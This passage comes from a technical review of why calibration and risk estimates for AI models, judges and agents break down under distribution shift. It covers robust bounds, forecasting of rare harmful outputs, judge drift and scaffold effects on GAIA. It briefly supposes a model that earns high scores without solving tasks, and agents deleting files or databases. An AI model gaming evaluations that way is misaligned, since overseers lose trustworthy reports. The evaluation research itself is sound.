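A simple limit concerns the odds. If the change multiplies the odds of a positive by at most $\Gamma$ and divides them by at most $\Gamma$, a rate of $r$ becomes a rate $r'$ with

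$$\frac{r}{r+\Gamma(1-r)} \le r' \le \frac{\Gamma r}{1-r+\Gamma r}.$$

A rate of 0.70 has odds of 2.33. With $\Gamma = 2$, the odds can fall to 1.17 or rise to 4.67, so the new rate is between 0.54 and 0.82. Applying the limit to both ends of the binning range, 0.59 to 0.81, also allows for sampling error and gives 0.42 to 0.89. For a bin of 200 runs with no positives, the upper bound rises from 0.019 to 0.038.

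Ai and Ren (2024) describe a similar condition in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, which researchers use when an unrecorded factor may distort estimates of a treatment's effect. The condition limits the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of odds. If the chance of a positive and the chance of a negative can each at most double or halve, a positive that had a probability of 0.70 could now have one between 0.40 and 0.85.

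Any such range is reliable only if its $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover the actual change in the odds. In the earlier example, a model that earns high scores without solving the tasks lowered the top bin's rate from 0.70 to 0.50. That divides the odds by 2.33, more than the factor of 2 used for the range of 0.54 to 0.82, so the new rate falls below the range.

### Distributionally robust bounds

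Distributionally robust methods limit how far the whole new population is from the old one and then look for the worst case within that limit. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure the distance with an $f$-divergence,

$$D_f(P \,\|\, P_0) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dP}{dP_0}\right) dP_0,$$

where $dP/dP_0$ is a case's importance weight and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The distance is zero if every weight is 1. For the chi-square divergence, $f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$, it is half the variance of the weights.

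If an event has probability $\beta$ in the old population, its lowest probability in any new population within distance $\rho$ is

$$g(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)},$$

or zero if this is negative. The highest is $\beta$ plus the same square root, up to a maximum of 1. Here are the highest new rates for three old rates, leaving sampling error aside:

| Old rate | Odds at most doubled | Chi-square distance at most 0.01 | Chi-square distance at most 0.1 |
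|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 | 0.0046 |

A distance of 0.01 barely affects the common event but allows the rarest one to become 15 times as common. A very rare event can become many times as frequent while the population changes only slightly, so a limit on the overall distance does little to restrict rare events.

If an event never happens in the old population, the formula keeps its rate at zero for every $\rho$, because any population that contains the event is infinitely far away. An evaluator who relies on the formula therefore assumes that the new model has no new ways to fail. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses for robot planning, doesn't require this assumption. It lets a fraction $\rho$ of cases change in any way and the rest move slightly, so an event's rate could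 rise from zero to at least $\rho$.

Cauchois and colleagues apply their bound to conformal prediction. The ordinary method includes every outcome whose error score is below a cut-off, which for 90% coverage is roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration errors. They show that protecting against the worst case only requires a higher percentile. With the chi-square divergence, this is about the 93.5th for an assumed distance of $\rho = 0.01$ and the 97.3rd for $\rho = 0.1$. If the true distance does not exceed the assumed one, coverage falls short of the target by at most a term proportional to $1/n$, which a small adjustment removes. If the evaluator assumes 0.01 and the true distance is 0.1, the formula guarantees only about 82% coverage.

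The researchers tested the robust method on new versions of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by carefully following the original procedures. The standard method covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. The robust method raised coverage on both, and its prediction sets were not much larger. These shifts were real and nobody designed them to suit the method, but only the images changed while the classifier stayed the same.

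A single limit on how much the whole population changes can be much too conservative when part of the change is visible. Ai and Ren therefore reweight the old cases to match the new mix of features, and use $\rho$ only to limit how much outcomes change among cases with the same features. When the weights are known and the limit uses the chi-square divergence, their prediction sets reach the target coverage for any change within the limit. If the weights are estimated, the guaranteed coverage is lower by a further term.

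The combined shift from the earlier examples shows how much reweighting for task length first can tighten the lower bound. Long tasks rise from a quarter of the top bin to three quarters, success rates fall to 0.60 on short tasks and 0.20 on long ones, and the bin's true rate falls to 0.30. A single chi-square limit on task length and label together must be at least 0.86 to include this population, which allows a rate as low as 0.10. If the evaluator reweights for task length first, a limit of 0.125 for each kind of task is enough. The lowest possible rates are then 0.60 on short tasks and 0.155 on long ones, which average 0.27 with the new shares.

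### How large a change to allow

These formulas turn an assumed size of change into a range of rates, but the old data don't determine that size. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question. Their method searches the calibration data for groups of cases on which the predictions do badly, such as the worst third along some direction in the features, and chooses a $\rho$ large enough to protect those groups. They describe this as well motivated but still heuristic. It protects against new data that resemble the harder parts of the calibration data, but a new model's behaviour may not resemble any part of the calibration data.

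*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that, for another measure of distance, coverage is guaranteed for every population within the chosen radius. If the user picks that radius heuristically, coverage is not guaranteed for the true population.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) prove a bound for classifiers whose inputs change while the frequency of each class stays the same. The guaranteed coverage falls in proportion to the size of the shift, which they treat as known in advance because, in some fields, physical constraints limit how much a sensor's readings can vary. When they added increasing noise and changes in appearance to images of handwritten digits, calibration on the old labels covered 72%, then 37%, then 24%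 of cases, with a target of 80%. Their best method, which needs no new labels, covered 90%, 76% and 53%. On a benchmark with 100 classes and a mild shift, it exceeded the target but listed 15 classes per image on average, compared with about six when they calibrated on labelled images from the new population.

No physical law limits how much a developer can change a model between releases. An evaluator could instead use the largest change between past releases as a bound, but a few releases are not enough to firmly bound the next change, just as the success rates of past models are not enough to firmly bound the next model's.

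The upper bound of 0.019 therefore applies only to the old runs. A new model could delete files in 10% of the same kind of run without contradicting the 200 negatives, because none of them came from that model.

### Estimating rare behaviours of language models

Sampling a model repeatedly on the same prompt gives evaluators more information than a single yes or no. A prompt that produced a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one in 1% of attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and uses the highest values in a small test set to forecast the highest values in a large deployment.

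The researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that the highest converted values rise along a straight line as the logarithm of the number of prompts grows. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplied $-\log p$ by 2/3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

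Jones and colleagues tested prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

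The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study shifts between the two, and they note that adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. Their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, far fewer than the billions a deployed model may receive.

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities as inputs, and estimating a small one by brute force is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model $q$, and weight each harmful answer by how probable it was under the original model $p$:

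$$\hat\mu = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge finds answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one, 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers instead of, most likely, none. On average, each has a weight of 1/1,000.

For five open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, even 10,000 samples are an imprecise standard for rare events. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% exact binomial interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

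The estimates were also very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be badly wrong for another prompt with the same meaning. The researchers predicted the worst case on unseen prompts well, but they created the unseen set by randomly splitting the rewordings, so it mostly tested new wordings of familiar questions.

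In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model instead of only shifting its activations. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independent reference values, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates were within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth on average, with 128 samples per estimate after training. Most of the events were simple enough to check, such as whether particular words appeared in the output, and the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

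Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a model can delete a database in two ways, one with probability 1 in a million and the other with probability 9 in a million. If the altered model almost always uses the first way, the samples will have stable weights and give an estimate close to 1 in a million, a tenth of the true figure. The estimator is still correct on average, because on very rare occasions the second way would appear with an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can't certify coverage of paths that never appeared. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an altered model. It samples from the original one and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. This still depends on recognising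 promising partial answers.

Evaluators with access to a new model's weights can rerun these methods on it instead of assuming that it behaves like its predecessors. But they still have to assume that the judge works as well on the new model's answers, and when harmful answers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimated rate will be about 11 times the true rate, however many samples the evaluator draws. By the rule of three, to show that the judge's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need to test it on about 30,000 answers reliably labeled harmless and see no false alarms.

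## Experiments with new models and new tasks

An AI judge may grade a new model's answers less accurately than the older answers that evaluators tested it on. Several researchers have measured such effects by fitting a judge or predictor on some models or tasks and testing it on others, using known correct labels for both.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on solutions from weaker, mostly older language models and tested them on solutions from stronger, mostly newer ones. Its main dataset, DeepScaleR, has about 40,000 competition-style maths problems with known answers. The weaker models' attempts at these problems were correct 17% to 26% of the time, and the stronger models' attempts 42% to 50%.

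In each test case, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model and had to pick the correct one. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Both test sets used the same problems, so only the source of the solutions changed.

The researchers trained three models as judges, each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate correct judgements written by GPT-4o, direct preference optimization (DPO) contrasts GPT-4o's correct judgements with its incorrect ones, and the last recipe combines the two. If $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ is the accuracy on solutions from group $e$ of a judge trained on group $t$, the two main measures are

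$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}),$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}).$$

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and recipe, with falls of 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. RefreshAdvantage was positive for all nine, with gains of 0.3 to 7.6 points. The table compares averages over the three recipes with the same judges before any training:

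| Judge | Untrained judge, strong minus weak solutions | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.3 | +3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −3.0 | +4.6 |
| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −3.4 | +3.8 |

The untrained judges lost about as much accuracy as the trained ones, so much of the FutureProof drop seems to come from the stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot, not from the judges' training going out of date. RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that the training data matters, because it compares two judges on the same solutions. The stronger models' solutions aren't better training data for every purpose, since judges trained on them scored about one point lower on average on the weaker models' solutions than judges trained on weak solutions.

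For an old calibration map, mistakes that are harder to spot are a concept shift, even if nothing is wrong with the judge.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained two of the three judges. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on the stronger models' answers, and retraining raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Giving an old judge some further training on the stronger models' solutions was a less reliable fix than training a new one. On DeepScaleR with DPO, it recovered about half of the RefreshAdvantage for Llama but less than a fifth for Mistral and none for Ministral. (Singh and colleagues write that the gap nearly disappears for the last two, but the accuracies they list don't support this.)

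New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. The researchers kept the source of the solutions fixed and compared each judge's accuracy on fresh solutions to problems from its training data with its accuracy on solutions to problems it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons on DeepScaleR, by 2 to 10 points. The unseen problems weren't much harder in themselves, since the untrained judges' accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points between the two sets.

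If an evaluator chooses a calibration set of runs on tasks that the judge saw in training, the bin rates will reflect the judge's unusually good performance on those tasks. Vovk and Petej's scoring rule that had memorised its training data is an extreme example of this problem.

The study measures only how often judges pick the better of two solutions. The drops in accuracy show that the relationship between verdict and label changed, but not how large the calibration error would be. Suppose a judge consistently picks the right solution in 60% of pairs, consistently picks the wrong one in 10%, and gives a verdict that depends on the order of the solutions in the other 30%. A consistent verdict is then right 60/70 = 86% of the time. If accuracy falls to 55% because more verdicts depend on the order, a consistent verdict is still right 55/65 = 85% of the time. If accuracy falls to 55% because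 the judge is consistently wrong more often, the figure is 55/70 = 79%. The same five-point loss of accuracy can therefore make the old probability of 86% too high by one point or by seven.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the questions. They use a predictor, often called an assessor, that estimates the model's chance of success before it answers. The assessor takes the question as input instead of a grader's score, but concept shift makes its estimates invalid, as it does a calibration map's.

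In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built predictors for 41 language models from the text of MMLU-Pro questions. They converted each question into numbers in four ways and tried three standard classifiers with each version, which gave 12 predictors per model. They tested the predictors on held-out MMLU-Pro questions and, for the 38 models with available results, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

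Most predictors were little better than guessing even on MMLU-Pro, and only a few had an AUC near 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that calibration suffered most. The model-predictor pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench Hard, so an evaluator couldn't have found the most robust predictor by testing on familiar questions.

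Predictors can do much better if their features describe what makes a question hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning a question requires or how unusual it is. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on these 19 numbers to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly.

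They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text, a random forest based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each predictor on questions from familiar tasks, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training.

To measure calibration, they used the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the fraction of successes in each bin:

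$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|,$$

where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, with mean prediction $\bar p_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Test questions | Demand ratings: AUC | ECE | Word embeddings: AUC | ECE | Fine-tuned Llama: AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
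| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.840 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.788 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.037 | 0.480 | 0.114 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did. On new benchmarks, it ranked them clearly worse, and its ECE was more than three times as high. The AUC of the predictor based on word embeddings fell from a respectable level to slightly below chance. For GPT-4o, this predictor's AUC was 0.40, meaning it gave failures a higher probability than successes more often than the reverse.

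One explanation is that wording and topic correlate with success on one benchmark but not on another. A predictor that relies on them faces concept shift when the benchmark changes, while a predictor that uses reasoning demands may face something closer to covariate shift. If so, choosing better features can make it possible to correct for the change by reweighting, at least in part.

The demand ratings didn't remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining losses mainly to combinations of demands that are rare or absent in the training benchmarks. Week-long tasks posed the same difficulty for importance weights. They expect that training data with better coverage of these combinations would bring performance on new benchmarks close to that on familiar ones, but they haven't tested this.

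Ranking and calibration can also fail separately. With demand ratings, the results for two of the models were:

| Model | AUC, familiar tasks | AUC, new benchmarks | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.826 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.710 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

For GPT-4o, the ranking held up fairly well but the calibration error quadrupled. For o1, the ranking became much worse but the calibration error hardly changed. An evaluator who monitored only one of these measures would have missed the main problem with one of the models.

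A low ECE on new benchmarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's ECE is calculated across all the benchmarks together. If the probabilities are too high on one benchmark and too low on another, the errors can cancel when questions from both fall in the same bin, just as the top bin's 0.70 combined different rates for short and long tasks.

### Why two models' calibration errors are hard to compare

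The difference in accuracy between o1 and GPT-4o may explain why probabilities appear to transfer to new benchmarks better for o1 in the last table. Over the whole collection, o1 answered 84% of questions correctly and GPT-4o 71%, and accuracy affects the usual error measures even when the relation between prediction and outcome is the same.

Suppose two models state their confidence in each answer. For both, answers with 90% confidence are right 85% of the time, and answers with 60% confidence are right 40% of the time. The only difference is how often each model is confident:

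| Model | Share of answers at 90% confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The weaker model's expected calibration error (ECE) is about twice as high only because it gives more answers at confidence levels where both models are badly overconfident. The same calibration map, which turns 90% into 85% and 60% into 40%, would be correct for both.

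Two models with the same calibration error can need opposite corrections. Suppose both give every answer with 70% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Both have an ECE of 0.10. A map fitted to the first model would raise the second model's confidence to 80%, which is 20 points too high. Without any correction, the error would be 10 points.

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), has a similar problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that always predicting a model's average success rate $q$ gives a score of $q(1-q)$. With the accuracies above, the score is 0.13 for o1 and 0.20 for GPT-4o, although both predictions are calibrated. *PredictaBoard* therefore also uses Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that this constant prediction always gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.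 On familiar questions, its best predictors had a Winkler's score of only about 0.15.

Another way to control for accuracy is to compare two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, so that their accuracies are equal. This makes the comparison of their confidence fairer, but these questions aren't a representative sample, so the errors measured on them don't show how far off either model's probabilities would be in ordinary use.

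### Estimating the success rate of an agent left out

The predictors in *General Scales* and *PredictaBoard* were fitted separately to each language model, so none was applied to a new model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested predictions for new agents while keeping the tasks fixed. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts give independent estimates, see a summary of everyone's reasoning and revise. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models playing different specialists, and used a single round with five panellists for this test.

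The experiments used three cybersecurity benchmarks. On Cybench, with 20 agents, and CyberGym, with 23, the panel estimated the overall success rate of one left-out agent at a time, given descriptions and results for the others. On BountyBench, which has ten agents and three kinds of task, the left-out result was one agent's success rate on one kind of task.

With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panel, estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for predicting the mean of the other agents. The panel estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates, so they ranked the missing results well.

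Calibration errors were also small, at 1.6 to 4.1 points. On BountyBench and Cybench, each success rate comes from only 40 tasks, so a perfectly calibrated panel could have errors that large by chance. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so chance would explain an error of at most about 0.6 points. The two CyberGym panels had errors of 2.2 and 2.6 points, so they were slightly but detectably miscalibrated.

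The largest miss on CyberGym came in the highest range of predictions, where the agent left out had done better than every agent the panel was shown. Evaluators care most about this case. When Lorenz and Fritz leave out an agent from the middle of the ranking, the panel can place it between weaker and stronger agents, but when a developer releases its best model yet, there is no stronger one to compare it with. Most of the tests leave out a mid-ranked agent, which is easier to predict, so the average error probably understates the error for a new leading model.

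The panels also relied on knowing the agents' identities. When the agents and benchmark were anonymised, the average correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guesses close to the average of the remaining agents tend to produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a strong agent lowers that average. With names and descriptions, the panels could use general knowledge about the models, and some descriptions hinted at the answer. For example, the description of Claude 4 Opus on Cybench refers to its "higher success rate".

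Memorised results don't seem to explain the accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall Cybench results without any context, their answers were off by 13 and 19 points. For agents whose results appeared after the panel model's training data ended, the estimates were off by 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly more than for all agents.

Lorenz and Fritz also asked for a plausible range around each estimate. These ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the researchers warn against treating them as confidence intervals. The test also covered only success rates for whole benchmarks. A panel could correctly predict that a new agent will solve 40% of the tasks without being able to tell which ones, or what a score of 0.8 on one of its runs would mean.

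### Updates that barely change the average

A new model may succeed on different questions than its predecessor even when the benchmark average barely changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two pairs of small open models on the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten sampled answers per question and the same sampling settings. Accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

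To decide which questions had changed, Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to tell whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error would explain. The index divides the change in a question's success rate by an estimate of its standard error, and a change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96.

| Update | Change in overall accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
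|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The overall gains were small because much larger gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Despite the overall gains, Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while both improved on average in the other three subjects tested. Changes on individual questions were only weakly correlated between Llama and Qwen (0.11), so one family's update would be a poor predictor of another's.

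The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. For Llama, Cacioli gives the number of changed questions as 426 in some places and 591 in others. The method also applies one standard error to every question, which is too small for questions of medium difficulty. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their observed rates over ten answers will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time, which is enough to count as a reliable change under the index. In a check that shuffled the version labels, the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range that chance could produce.

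But many of the changes were far too large to be sampling noise. Among the questions that the index flagged, the median change was 0.90 for Qwen, or nine answers out of ten, and 0.50 for Llama.

Suppose an evaluator uses the old version's success rate on each question as the probability that the new version will answer it correctly. The old rate is 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the other half, so the average is 50%. If the new version answers 75% of the first half correctly and 29% of the second half, its average is 52%. Overall accuracy has changed by two points, but the probabilities are 15 points too high for the first half and 19 points too low for the second.

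Success rates carried over from an earlier version of a model will tend to be too extreme. Among the Llama questions that the old version rarely got right, leaving out those at 0% for both versions, the new version did better on 163 of 454 and worse on none. Among those the old version usually got right, leaving out those at 100% for both, the new version did worse on 105 of 187 and better on none. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because rates near 0% can't fall much and rates near 100% can't rise much. An old rate of ten out of ten may also have been partly luck.

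Checking the new version with a single answer per question doesn't detect these changes well. Cacioli compared the Llama results with one answer from each version at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next word. The single-answer comparison missed 42% of the questions that the index had flagged, and 25% of the changes it did show counted as noise under the index.

Successive releases don't always improve in the same direction either. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave language models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. They then checked whether answers to the two questionnaires correlated as they do among 2,058 real respondents. Their term "calibration" refers to these correlations, not to probabilities of success.

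For three releases of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they kept the procedure and a panel of 14 pairs of questionnaires fixed:

| Release | Correlations with the right sign | Average error in the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13 of 14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 13 of 14 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10 of 14 | 0.40 |

The newest release did worst on both measures, but the panel has only 14 pairs, and the fall in the first column is a difference of three pairs. A Qwen model got the sign right for 83% of a larger set of 139 pairs but only 71% of this panel, so the panel can be off by more than ten points. Lee and Wang treat the order of the three releases as only indicative. Their result doesn't establish that Llama 3.3 is worse at the task, but it also doesn't support assuming that a newer release will do at least as well as the one an evaluator has already checked.

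## Experiments with new scaffolds and stronger elicitation

A new scaffold can change how often a model succeeds even when the model and the tasks stay the same. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured this effect with a pre-registered experiment, recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose AI assistants. Answering them takes several steps and often requires browsing the web or reading files. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest of its three levels and 86 from the second, with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Google and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Each model was to attempt each question three times with each of three scaffolds:

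- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles. One plans, one uses the tools, and one reviews the answer and can send it back.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without tools, then gives the plan to the same model in a fresh prompt to carry out.

GAIA's official scorer checked the answers against a key, so no AI judge was involved. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a software error.

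### Gaps of up to 28 points

Most of the unfinished runs were caused by a fault in Anthropic's software. Its servers began to report failed web fetches with an error code that its own programming library didn't recognise. This ended 314 runs, all by Anthropic models using one of the two planning scaffolds. Starace analysed the data both with these runs counted as failures and with them excluded. The accuracies below exclude them, and the last two columns show the gap between the best and worst scaffold under each treatment.

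| Level and model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap (points) | Gap if faulted runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Haiku | 46% | 48% | 23% | 25 | 23 |
| 1, Sonnet | 66% | 79% | 79% | 13 | 7 |
| 1, Opus | 83% | 81% | 84% | 3 | 13 |
| 1, Gemini | 79% | 83% | 84% | 6 | 6 |
| 1, GPT-5.5 | 81% | 84% | 85% | 4 | 4 |
| 2, Haiku | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 20 |
| 2, Sonnet | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 10 |
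| 2, Opus | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 14 |
| 2, Gemini | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| 2, GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus at Level 2, is accurate only if the faulted runs would have succeeded as often as the others. With Planner-Actor-Rater, 180 of Opus's 258 runs succeeded and 43 hit the fault. Opus's accuracy would have been 70% if all 43 had failed anyway and 86% if all had succeeded, so Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over ReAct was between 14 and 31 points.

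The scaffolds also had different tools, although the original plan called for identical ones. ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a simpler web search and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem, and it still shows large differences. Haiku did about 25 points better with Planner-Actor-Rater at both levels, while Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor at Level 2 (95% confidence interval 4 to 19).

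The small gaps may be noise. Each gap is the best of three noisy results minus the worst, so noise alone can make it positive even if the scaffolds are equally good. For GPT-5.5, no difference between two scaffolds was clearly distinguishable from zero.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how large the noise can be in a smaller experiment. Changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by up to 27 points, or four of the 15 tasks. Rerunning one model with the same scaffold changed its result by two tasks, or 13 points.

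Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1, the gaps within the Anthropic family shrink as the models get stronger, from 25 points to 13 to 3. At Level 2, the gaps are 26, 22 and 28, so the prediction failed on the harder questions. Counting the faulted runs as failures gives 20, 10 and 14, which isn't a steady decline either.

Opus may have had little room to vary at Level 1 because it scored above 80% with every scaffold. Or a poor scaffold may hold back a stronger model more on hard tasks, because more of the model's ability can go unused. Starace's data can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.5's small gaps between scaffolds at both levels show that strong models aren't always sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

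### When a more elaborate scaffold does worse

Replacing a scaffold with a more elaborate one can lower the success rate, because the model can no longer use the old method. At Level 1, Haiku succeeded in 73 of 159 runs with ReAct but in only 36 with planner-then-executor. Even if all five faulted runs had succeeded, the total would have been 41. The difference in tools probably doesn't explain the drop, because Haiku also succeeded in 73 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools as planner-then-executor.

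Opus seems to show a similar drop at Level 1, from 83% with ReAct to 70% with planner-then-executor, but the drop disappears without the faulted runs. Changing the test software, as METR has done, can therefore affect success rates even if the scaffold's design stays the same.

A model fine-tuned on one scaffold can do much worse in others. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared open models on SWE-bench Verified using four coding scaffolds. One model, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, was fine-tuned on agent runs from one of them, OpenHands. It solved 49.7% of the problems there but only 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold of about 100 lines of code. Another model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, which mostly failed to parse the model's tool calls. A calibration set containing only OpenHands runs would have no examples of that kind of failure.

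Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops to fine-tuning because the original models' scores varied by fewer percentage points. The difference is less clear in relative terms. The original Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-swe-agent, losing 72% of its successes, while the Nebius model lost 59%. The researchers also took the fine-tuned models' OpenHands results from published figures instead of running those tests themselves.

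### Low and high elicitation

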